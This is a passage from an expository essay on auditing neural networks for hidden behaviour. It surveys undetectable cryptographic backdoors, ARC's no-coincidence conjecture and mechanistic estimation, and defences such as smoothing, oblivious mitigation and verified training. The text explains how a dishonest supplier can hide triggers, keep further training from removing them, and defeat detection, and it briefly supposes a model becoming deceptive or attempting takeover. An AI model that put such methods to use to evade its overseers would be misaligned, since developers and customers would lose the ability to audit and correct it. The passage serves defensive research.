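Satisfiability solvers run into the same difficulty. We can express factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in RSA encryption as a formula with a few million variables, no bigger than some formulas from chip design. No solver comes close to solving it, because the number is the product of two large primes picked at random to make it hard to factor.

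An adversary can also remove helpful structure without any cryptography. One of the benchmark sets in the verification competition comes from Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. A simple identity shows how this is possible. The neuron in the earlier example received a value z between 2 and 4, and for any z,

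z = 3 + ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z)

The original neuron was always on, but each of the two ReLUs that replace it may be on or off, so a verifier now has to consider separate cases. Li and Nguyen's tool is meant to create harder tests for verifiers, not to hide anything. But it shows that a network can be easy to verify because of how it is written rather than what it computes.

The argument from fixed size is stronger here, because the Random Fourier Features backdoor has little guaranteed security when the trigger is very small and the network is modest in size. However, the supplier can choose a larger trigger or network, much as cryptographers choose longer keys.

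A defender of the reply can still argue that ordinary training, without interference, does not produce networks of this kind, and the cryptographic theorems do not contradict that. But to rely on this claim, an auditor has to know that nobody interfered, and the Random Fourier Features backdoor shows that even complete training records may not be enough to establish that.

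## The reply that surprising behaviour always has an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect people to be able to understand networks that generalise. ARC starts from the broader belief that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation in the network's structure, though perhaps one that only a computer can use. If so, the hardness theorems would still be true, but someone who had the explanation, or who built it up while training the network, could answer questions that are infeasible for an auditor with only the finished weights.

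### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians widely believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* discusses the mathematician Timothy Gowers's explanation of this belief. There is no apparent reason for π to favour a digit, especially not a reason that would have no visible effect on the first million digits. Without a reason, a bias would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's general principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

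The reason need not be a proof. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal explanation for this pattern, but they can prove the pattern holds only under assumptions stronger than the Riemann hypothesis.

### The conjecture

ARC wanted a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false, so it turned to reversible circuits. These are Boolean circuits in which every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, sends different inputs to different outputs. A reversible circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

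The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The advice serves as the explanation. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each, with each gate chosen at random and applied to three randomly chosen bits.

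Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in such a circuit. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2²ⁿ of these inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

because (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) raised to the power 2ⁿ is about 1/e, and the exponent here is 2ⁿ times as large. For n = 20, there are about 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to build a circuit to ARC's recipe, but the chance of P is only about one in 10⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. We should not expect luck alone to produce a single example.

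Yet some circuits do have property P, such as one that flips every bit. Its structure makes it obvious that an input ending in zeros always produces an output ending in ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some feature that sets it apart from nearly all random circuits, and that a verifier can detect this feature when given a short string.

ARC chose this property after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so always outputting 1 would be no coincidence. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few inputs. With property P, a verifier that tried random inputs ending in zeros would typically need about 2ⁿ attempts to find a violation.

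### Why the conjecture stops at 99 per cent

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-complete. To prove hardness, take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and build a reversible circuit that receives three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves its input unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If some x satisfies D, then an input with that x and an all-zero z comes out unchanged, which violates P. If no x satisfies D, an all-zero z always becomes all ones. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

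Suppose V had to reject every circuit without property P, whatever advice π it was given. Any π that V accepted would then be a short proof that the circuit has P. A coNP-complete problem would have short proofs for its "yes" answers, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

The 99 per cent threshold allows V to accept some circuits that lack P. For example, a circuit might leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n. By the same estimate as before, it has a chance of about 1/e, or 37 per cent, of having property P. V can accept every circuit of this form once the advice identifies the untouched bits, because such circuits are a tiny share of the total. An explanation in ARC's sense therefore shows why a behaviour would not be an outrageous coincidence, but does not guarantee that the behaviour occurs.

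The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026. ARC suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P by chance. A refutation would be a major result because, as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post by an outside author, points out, it would imply that NP differs from coNP and hence that P differs from NP.

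The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions in which V wrongly accepts as small a fraction of circuits as we like but takes longer to run. The post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists lean the same way. Jacob Hilton of ARC finds the stronger versions plausible and doesn't think they are much evidence against the original.

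Another critic appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program. For example, a program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and there might be no simpler explanation. Hilton replied that we have to count the candidates. Ten bits can describe 1,024 possibilities, so we should expect about ten of them to show a one-in-a-hundred pattern by chance. ARC's principle applies only when chance would be unlikely to produce even one case among all the candidates.

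### Triangles and random networks

Before settling on circuits, ARC tested the idea on random graphs and found that it held. The graphs have three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is linked with a probability of about 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and a probability of 1 per cent, the expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a few thousand. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if its number of triangles grew faster than n^1.75, which is ten million in this example.

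ARC proved that a verifier given short advice can recognise all sufficiently large graphs of this kind, while the chance that it accepts a random graph tends to zero. The verifier has to run in linear time, because with polynomial time it could count the triangles. Advice works because a graph with so many triangles always has some large-scale irregularity in its edges, which the verifier can detect using one number per vertex. Other researchers extended the result to larger polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle properly.

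The evidence for reversible circuits is weaker. ARC looked at small circuits drawn at random from those with property P and each time found an obvious reason for the property, but circuits that small have little room for a complicated one.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the question closer to AI by looking for neural networks that behave like random functions. They found that in very wide networks with random weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on standard Gaussian inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition. The ReLU does not, unless a constant is subtracted to make its average zero. With ordinary ReLUs, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49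 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 as layers are added. With tanh, correlations shrink towards 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Their version of P is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As written, this property is too common. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so about 37 per cent of random networks have the property if the outputs are nearly independent. V would have to accept all of them, which contradicts the 99 per cent clause. Defining the property on only half of the output entries would make it rare enough.

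More seriously, the independence may be too weak unless the width grows exponentially with the depth, whereas random reversible circuits of polynomial size come much closer to random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true.

### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle, the conjecture can be true even if explanations are hard to find. If a circuit has property P for an obvious reason, obfuscating the circuit hides that reason. But the original circuit and the random choices the obfuscator made are still good advice, because a verifier can use them to repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches.

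ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm uses it to answer questions such as how often the network would do something catastrophic. ARC thinks this is safer than assuming that people will be able to understand the structures that matter.

The remaining problem is to obtain the explanation. ARC proposes building it during training, while the structure is forming, instead of trying to recover it from the finished weights. This could help a developer who controls the training run. It would help much less if a customer bought the network from a dishonest supplier, because the supplier would have to hand over the record of how it chose the weights, including any secret key.

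### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a developer has a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, and wants to train a model to produce fewer catastrophic outputs. The developer first needs to know how often these outputs occur, but sampling is impractical when they are very rare.

Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, while waiting for the conditions to occur together would take about 10¹⁸.

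ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this hope. Let M be a type of network and θ its weights. Each network receives a random input x and some background information c, and ARC wants to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The principle states that for every M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, some explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ lets G do the following for every tolerance ε:

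- G runs in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
- On average over c, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
- G is mechanistic.

The background information c prevents the explanation π from just containing the answer. If there were only one average to estimate, π could be that number, but π is too short to list the answers for every possible c.

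ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimator derives its answer from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, which the estimator needs to give the right answer.

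Ordinary sampling already meets the requirements on time and error, so no hardness theorem can show that they are impossible to meet. The principle's substantive claim therefore depends entirely on the word ARC has not defined. An estimator that only matched sampling would be no use against a backdoor with a single trigger among 2³⁰⁰ inputs. ARC is counting on an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on networks with a lot of structure, as trained networks presumably have.

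The "train and explain" version of the principle deals with finding the explanation. For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm E that uses the same seed to produce π. E should take at most a fixed multiple of the time T takes, and the π it produces should let G compete with sampling on average over s and c. E has access to every step of training, so it can update the explanation as the weights change. If E took as long as T, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

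E may have to report facts that nobody can check from the weights alone. If T tried a huge number of random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average, E could record this, but G would have to rely on the record without checking it. ARC accepts this because the principle is a claim about average accuracy over training runs, and E is part of the developer's own process.

### Following a distribution through a network

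Cumulant propagation, the method ARC has developed furthest, produces mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of a network's average behaviour deduced from its weights. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method calculates the cumulants of the signals at each layer from those at the layer before, without running the network on any input.

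A tiny network can illustrate the steps. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and its output is

ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

1. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. The ReLU turns such an input into a signal with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341.
3. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. Steps like this, which only add up weighted signals, introduce no new error.
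4. If the difference were Gaussian, its ReLU would have a mean of 0.329, so this is the estimate.

The true answer is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference is not Gaussian. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. The problem is smaller in a wide network, because each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related signals and such sums are close to Gaussian.

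Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked this out for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They track cumulants up to some order K and approximate the activation function by the first few terms of a series of polynomials. In a naive version, the error stops falling with width, because cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, such as variances, do not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these cumulants more carefully, and add one extra summary number when K is odd. With these two corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

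They prove that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes n²/ε², which is n times as long. The result applies when the target ε² is no larger than about 1/n², with the error averaged over random choices of the weights.

The experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256 with four hidden layers, the method was more accurate than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

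The result on rare events is more relevant to auditing. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output crossed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer, or about one in 570,000, and it remained better than every alternative they tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. Analysing the weights therefore gave more information than the same amount of testing, though the rare events arose by chance in random networks and nobody had hidden them.

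ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation can't do this yet, because it ignores high-order cumulants, and training can make particular ones important. ARC hopes that advice could identify which ones to track. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, but ARC notes that this could fail if a network first computes a one-way function of its own weights and the structure that matters is in the result. In the 2025 post, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the output weights trained.

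### A contest on deeper networks

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these methods in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants wrote programs to predict the average value of each neuron in the last layer of a random ReLU network, given the network's weights and a fixed compute budget. They could use any method, including sampling.

The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget was enough to run each about 65,000 times. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, written by a participant, listed the approach that includes cumulant propagation as "closed as a competitor".

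For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1. In Phase 2 it was 1/64, which matches their own four-layer experiments. On the public leaderboard in September, an entry that tracked third-order cumulants and a rough version of the fourth had an error within about 25 per cent of the leaders', though it used more computation. Submissions closed on 17 October, with the winners due in mid-November.

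Phase 1 therefore gives the clearest finding so far, which is unfavourable. At that depth and width, even untrained networks with no hidden structure were easier to understand by running them than by using mechanistic methods. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* notes that tracking more cumulants is not a simple remedy, because higher orders improve the estimates at first but eventually make them diverge. ARC has not fully solved this problem, though it expects it to matter mainly for much narrower networks.

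### Two bets

Some critics doubt that ARC's explanations would be useful even if it found them. In the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), one reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like if nobody could read it. Christiano, who returned that year to lead ARC, answered that an estimator using the explanation would give a lower chance of victory in positions where the model was not trying to win, because the explanation would have to include whatever makes trying effective. He said the explanation would still never yield the statement "the model is not trying to win". Similarly, the estimated chance that investigating some incident would uncover something terrible should jump if the model is attempting a takeover. Christiano conceded that this fails if investigators would never notice the takeover, and that this case needs further philosophical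 work.

Another reader objected that no set of facts about a network's computation can settle whether it is aligned. The same action can be helpful or negligent depending on what someone meant by a request, what they knew and whom it affects, and none of that is in the weights. ARC's scheme leaves much of this judgment to the catastrophe detector or to whoever chooses the question. The objection is weaker against the narrower aim of estimating how often a network does something its developers have already specified.

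Christiano says the whole plan depends on two separate bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks very likely. Calculations and simulations have often surprised mathematicians and physicists, and in nearly every case someone has eventually worked out why. Neural networks may differ only in being far more complicated. But nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's weights how often it will solve a given type of maths problem, and ARC can't yet fully explain even the tiny trained networks in its AlgZoo collection.

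The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. People have found and explained thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, and ARC hopes that it can find their explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%. This bet matters most for auditing because it is the one the hardness theorems bear on.

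Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass humans make its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

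## The reply that hidden behaviour can be removed or prevented without being found

An auditor who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor may still make any backdoor useless. Several of the cryptographers who proved the limits on detection have since worked on mitigation, which means making a network's outputs safe without first finding out whether anyone tampered with it. Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorems, compares this to hand washing, which people do without checking for germs and which does no harm if there are none.

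*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a network to pick out suspicious returns. As in the bank example, a dishonest supplier could sell slight changes to a return that get it approved. The supplier could also build in a secret blacklist of people whose returns the network always flags. Some mitigations stop the first abuse but not the second.

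### Averaging over nearby inputs

The paper by Goldwasser and colleagues that introduced undetectable backdoors also proposed a defence called immunisation. The customer makes many copies of the input, adds separate Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on them and averages the outputs. The noise disrupts a trigger that depends on a small, precise change. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, about 1,060 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent probability, however many inputs the network has.

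Let h be the original network, h̃ the averaged version, d the number of inputs and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each. Then

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

The first bound holds for any network, even one built maliciously. The second requires the true answer to be smooth, changing by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. In this version of the theorem, the inputs must also be spread evenly over some region. A customer who doubts these conditions can test the accuracy of h̃ directly.

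The smoothness condition is strict for networks with many inputs. Suppose d = 10,000, and the customer wants a trigger of size 1 to move the output by no more than 0.25. The first bound then requires σ to be about 15.4. To keep the added error below 0.1, the true answer can change by at most 0.1 when the input moves by about 3,000 times the size of the trigger. Smoothing may do better in practice than this bound suggests. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter found experimentally that several ordinary image classifiers remained useful after smoothing.

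Their method, randomised smoothing, is for classifiers and takes a majority vote instead of an average. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describe its guarantee. If the winning answer comes up with probability p on noisy copies of x, the smoothed classifier gives that same answer on every input within a distance

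R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is at most t. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius R is 0.13 if p is 60 per cent, 0.64 if p is 90 per cent and 1.16 if p is 99 per cent. More noise increases R only as long as p stays high, and it tends to push p towards one half, where R is zero. Randomised smoothing therefore needs the network itself to be steady around x, whereas immunisation needs the true answer to be smooth.

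A certified answer stays the same under small changes to the input, but it can still be wrong. To blacklist someone, the supplier can make the network wrong throughout a neighbourhood of that person's tax return. Most noisy copies of the return then produce the wrong answer, so the customer receives that answer with a large certified radius. Accuracy tests would not reveal this, because hardly any other returns fall in the neighbourhood. Immunisation has the same weakness, since its accuracy bound is only an average. Both methods also fail against triggers larger than the noise was meant to handle, and a supplier who knows σ can design such a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make their signature backdoor survive noise.

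Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can also prevent customers from removing a backdoor by training the network further. The supplier can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the training goal. The backdoor would remain, although the customer would notice that further training had no effect.

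### Asking about unrelated inputs

A supplier can prepare for smoothing because all the noisy copies lie near the original input. Oblivious defence avoids this by running the network on inputs that are each, taken alone, unrelated to the original.

*Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), the slides for the same MIT lecture, illustrates the idea with a calculator that has occasional bugs. A user who wants 595 + 1,431 but worries that the calculator might get that sum wrong can pick a random number r, compute 595 + r and 1,431 − r, and add the results. The user repeats this with many values of r and takes the most common answer. If the faults are rare and scattered at random, that answer is almost certainly right. Computer scientists call a problem random self-reducible if the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs.

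Polynomials have this property. Suppose the true answers come from a polynomial f of degree d in n variables, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The supplier's network M is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of all inputs. To find f(x*), the defender takes three steps:

1. Pick a random direction b, which gives the line ℓ(t) = x* + t·b.
2. Run M on the d + 1 points ℓ(1), ℓ(2), …, ℓ(d + 1).
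3. Find the polynomial in t, of degree at most d, that fits all the answers, and take its value at t = 0.

Along a line, f is a polynomial in t alone, so d + 1 correct values determine it, and its value at t = 0 is f(x*). Each point on its own is equally likely to be any input, so M is wrong there with probability at most 1/(3(d + 1)). By the union bound, the probability that M is wrong on at least one of the d + 1 points is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, (d + 1) × 1/(3(d + 1)) = 1/3. The defender therefore gets the right value with probability at least 2/3. If the defender repeats this on 101 random lines and takes the most common value, the result is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

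For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ modulo 101, which has degree 2, and let x* be (3, 5). If b is (2, 7), the three points are (5, 12), (7, 19) and (9, 26), where the correct answers are 60, 32 and 32. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at 0 is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 180 − 96 + 32 = 116, which is 15 modulo 101, the correct product of 3 and 5. The defender gets this answer without running M on (3, 5), where the supplier may have made it return anything.

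This takes far less work than learning the polynomial again. A polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables can have about 168 million coefficients, but the defender needs to run the network only four times for each line.

### What counts as a secure mitigation

The formal definition compares the defender with a simulator. The defender can run the suspect network M and draw clean examples from the true data distribution. The simulator can draw examples from the same distribution but has no access to M. According to Alam and Saalmann, a mitigation is secure if some simulator's answer has nearly the same distribution as the defender's, for every input and every accurate M. The defender's answers must also be accurate, and producing them must take far fewer resources than training a new network.

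Because the simulator never sees M, nothing the supplier put into M can noticeably affect the defender's answers. This covers both the blacklist and the doctored returns. The definition requires M to be accurate on average, but the customer can check that on a modest number of clean examples. The customer only has to trust that the true answers have the right structure.

In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs and the original function, but the trigger is random. In the setting discussed here, the attacker controls neither the distribution nor the true answers, but may choose any input. These assumptions are nearly opposite, so a defence can be possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

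### Which tasks have enough structure

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that secure mitigation is possible when the true answers are close to one of three kinds of function and the inputs are uniformly distributed:

| True answers | What the defender gets | Accuracy the suspect network needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function of n real numbers | One answer at a time, within δ | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs |
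| Polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One answer at a time, within δ | Within δ divided by roughly (nd²)ᵈ on most inputs |
| "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits | A complete clean model | Average squared error of at most (τ/6)² |

The requirements in the first two rows come from geometry. In a 100-dimensional ball, only one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius, so nearly all random points are close to the surface. The points on the defender's line are therefore usually far from the input in question, and small errors grow when the defender extrapolates back to it. For a linear function of 1,000 inputs, getting an answer within 1 unit requires a network that is usually accurate to within 1/20,000. The supplier can still decide where the answer falls within that 1-unit margin. A refined method for linear functions removes any systematic bias and reduces the growth in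 error, as long as the noise in the true data is not malicious.

For the third row, the defender writes the function as a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of chosen bits are 1. A function is Fourier-heavy if every parity in the sum has a weight of at least τ. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy. The defender runs the suspect network to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from clean data. Any accurate enough network gives the same list of parities, so the supplier cannot influence the result. But for decision trees ten questions deep, the theorem applies only if the network is wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

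No such method can work for every task. If the true answers follow no pattern, a network's answers on other inputs give no information about the correct answer for the input in question. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. It implies that a defender who can only run the suspect network can do little better than train a new one when the data distribution is unrestricted. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether reading the weights would help.

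Language tasks are outside all three classes. Nobody knows how to work out the right reply to one prompt from a model's replies to random, unrelated prompts. Uniformly random text is gibberish, and a model's performance on real text doesn't show how it handles gibberish. Most prompts also have many acceptable replies, so voting for the most common one may not work. Vafa lists it as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. Until someone answers it, oblivious defence can't help an auditor of a language model.

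### When mitigation is easier than detection

Mitigation can also make a kind of detection possible. In the polynomial example, the defender can compare the reconstructed answer with the network's answer on x*. If they differ, the network is almost certainly wrong on x*, and x* may be a trigger. This is run-time detection, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems on undetectable backdoors, which rule out static detection.

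Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied this relationship in a setting where the trainer is honest and an attacker looks for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. A detector must flag such inputs, while a mitigator may either flag them or answer them correctly. For classification, where each input has one right answer, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. The comparison just described turns a mitigator into a detector, and a detector is already a mitigator because it can flag whatever the model would get wrong.

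The comparison fails when an input has many right answers, because two good models will often give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser use this to construct a text-generation task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. Each question has a level of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question is itself a harder question, so an attacker can feed the model its own answers until it fails. Half of the questions are encrypted, so a detector can't determine how hard they are. The mitigator doesn't need to determine their difficulty, because it uses some extra data to answer slightly harder questions than the model can. If training used a million examples, the mitigator needs on the order of a thousand more.

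The result depends on strong cryptographic assumptions and a very artificial task. It also doesn't cover backdoors, since Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer and say that even the equivalence for classification may fail without that assumption. But it shows that, for tasks with many right answers, a proof that nobody can detect bad inputs doesn't settle whether someone can make them harmless.

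### Taking the random numbers out of the supplier's hands

Prevention may be easier than cure for the backdoors that are hardest to detect. Since the white-box constructions of 2022 and 2026 tamper only with the random numbers, a proof that the supplier ran the right procedure on the right data would be no protection by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the random numbers as well:

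- The customer supplies them.
- The supplier proves that it drew them honestly.
- Several servers generate them together, using a protocol that gives truly random results as long as at least one server is honest.

The check would be simple for the networks in these theorems, because training never changes their random first layer. The customer can compare the delivered first-layer weights with the numbers that the customer or the servers produced. If they match, the supplier cannot have planted a key in that layer. The lattice assumption would then help the customer, because it implies that nobody can efficiently find a strong colliding pair in an honestly random first layer of the 2026 kind.

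If training later changes every layer, the customer also needs evidence about all the steps in between. The supplier can attach a succinct proof, a short cryptographic certificate that the final weights came from running the agreed procedure on the agreed data and random numbers. The proof is quick to check and need not reveal the data. If the customer has private training data, the two sides can instead use secure two-party computation, which lets them train the network together without the supplier seeing the data or departing from the procedure.

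Both options take a lot of work. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that producing a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. In April 2026, Vafa said there was a lot of active research on making the approach efficient, but that it still had "a long way to go" because good models are so large. For now, verified training is not a practical safeguard for a large commercial model.

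Proofs that a network was trained as agreed would leave gaps even if they took little computation. They suit a customer who knows exactly how to train the network and only needs someone else's computers. If the customer is also paying for expertise, the supplier chooses the procedure, and a proof that the supplier followed it is much less useful. A supplier who provides the training data can still poison them. Alam and Saalmann explain that cryptography can force a dishonest party to follow a protocol but cannot stop it from choosing bad inputs. A proof also wouldn't help if the agreed procedure, followed honestly, produced a model that behaves badly.

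### What the training process can reveal

Developers who train their own models have no supplier to distrust, and they can record everything that happens during training. ARC hopes that such knowledge could help even in the worst case, because the theorem about polynomial-size circuits depends on the attacker having a secret key that the defender lacks. With the key, the defender could compute the original function on the given input and compare the result with the circuit's answer. Watching a model's training might give a developer a similar advantage. ARC's later "train and explain" proposal relies on the same kind of access.

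ARC presents this as a possibility and has not proved how much a defender would gain. The gain would depend largely on what the record contains. A dishonest supplier would leave out how it generated its random numbers, the only information that would reveal the Random Fourier Features backdoor.

A developer's own record would have no such omission. But the attacker in the theorem has a short key and knows where it is, whereas nobody chooses a key in ordinary training. If a model became deceptive during training, the information needed to expose it would be spread over a vast number of small weight changes, and the developer would still need an efficient way to extract it.

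## Whether ordinary training produces computation that resists reading

Developers who train their own models don't plant cryptographic keys in them or obfuscate their computation. The theorems on hidden behaviour are therefore relevant to these models only if gradient descent can produce computation that no efficient method can interpret, even when nobody intends it to.

### What gradient descent fails to learn

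One reason to doubt that ordinary training can produce computation that resists reading is that gradient descent is bad at learning functions that resemble cryptography. The standard example is parity. Each input is a list of n numbers, all +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the numbers in a secret set S of positions. School algebra can recover S, because each labelled example gives one linear equation (modulo 2) about which positions belong to S. Slightly more than n examples are usually enough.

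Gradient descent has trouble because a network that uses nearly all the positions in S still does no better than chance. If S has 150 positions and the network multiplies the numbers in 149 of them, its output is right only when the missing number is +1, which is half the time.

The gradient contains almost no information about S either. With a squared-error loss, a weight's gradient depends on S only through the average of the label times the slope, where the slope is how fast the output changes with that weight. If we scale the slope so that its square averages 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ possible parities add up to 1, so the squared correlation for a random S is 2⁻ⁿ on average. With n = 300, the typical correlation is about 10⁻⁴⁵, far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which are about one part in ten million.

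All statistical-query algorithms, which are methods that learn only from approximate averages, run into this problem. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a version for gradient descent that averages over the whole data distribution and adds random noise to the weights at each step. The theorem covers any network of polynomial size and any starting weights. Suppose the learning rate and the gradients stay below 2^(n/10). Then, if n is large enough, training for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps with a noise variance of at least 2^(−n/10) cannot reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). If n = 300 is large enough, a network trained under these conditions for a billion steps with a noise variance of one billionth would be right at most 50.0000001 per cent of the time.

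Short parities are much easier to learn. There are only 44,850 ways to choose two positions out of 300, but roughly 10⁸⁹ ways to choose 150. Abbe and Sandon show that this kind of gradient descent can efficiently learn random parities of k positions exactly when k stays bounded as n grows.

The result also depends on averaging over many examples. Their general bound is

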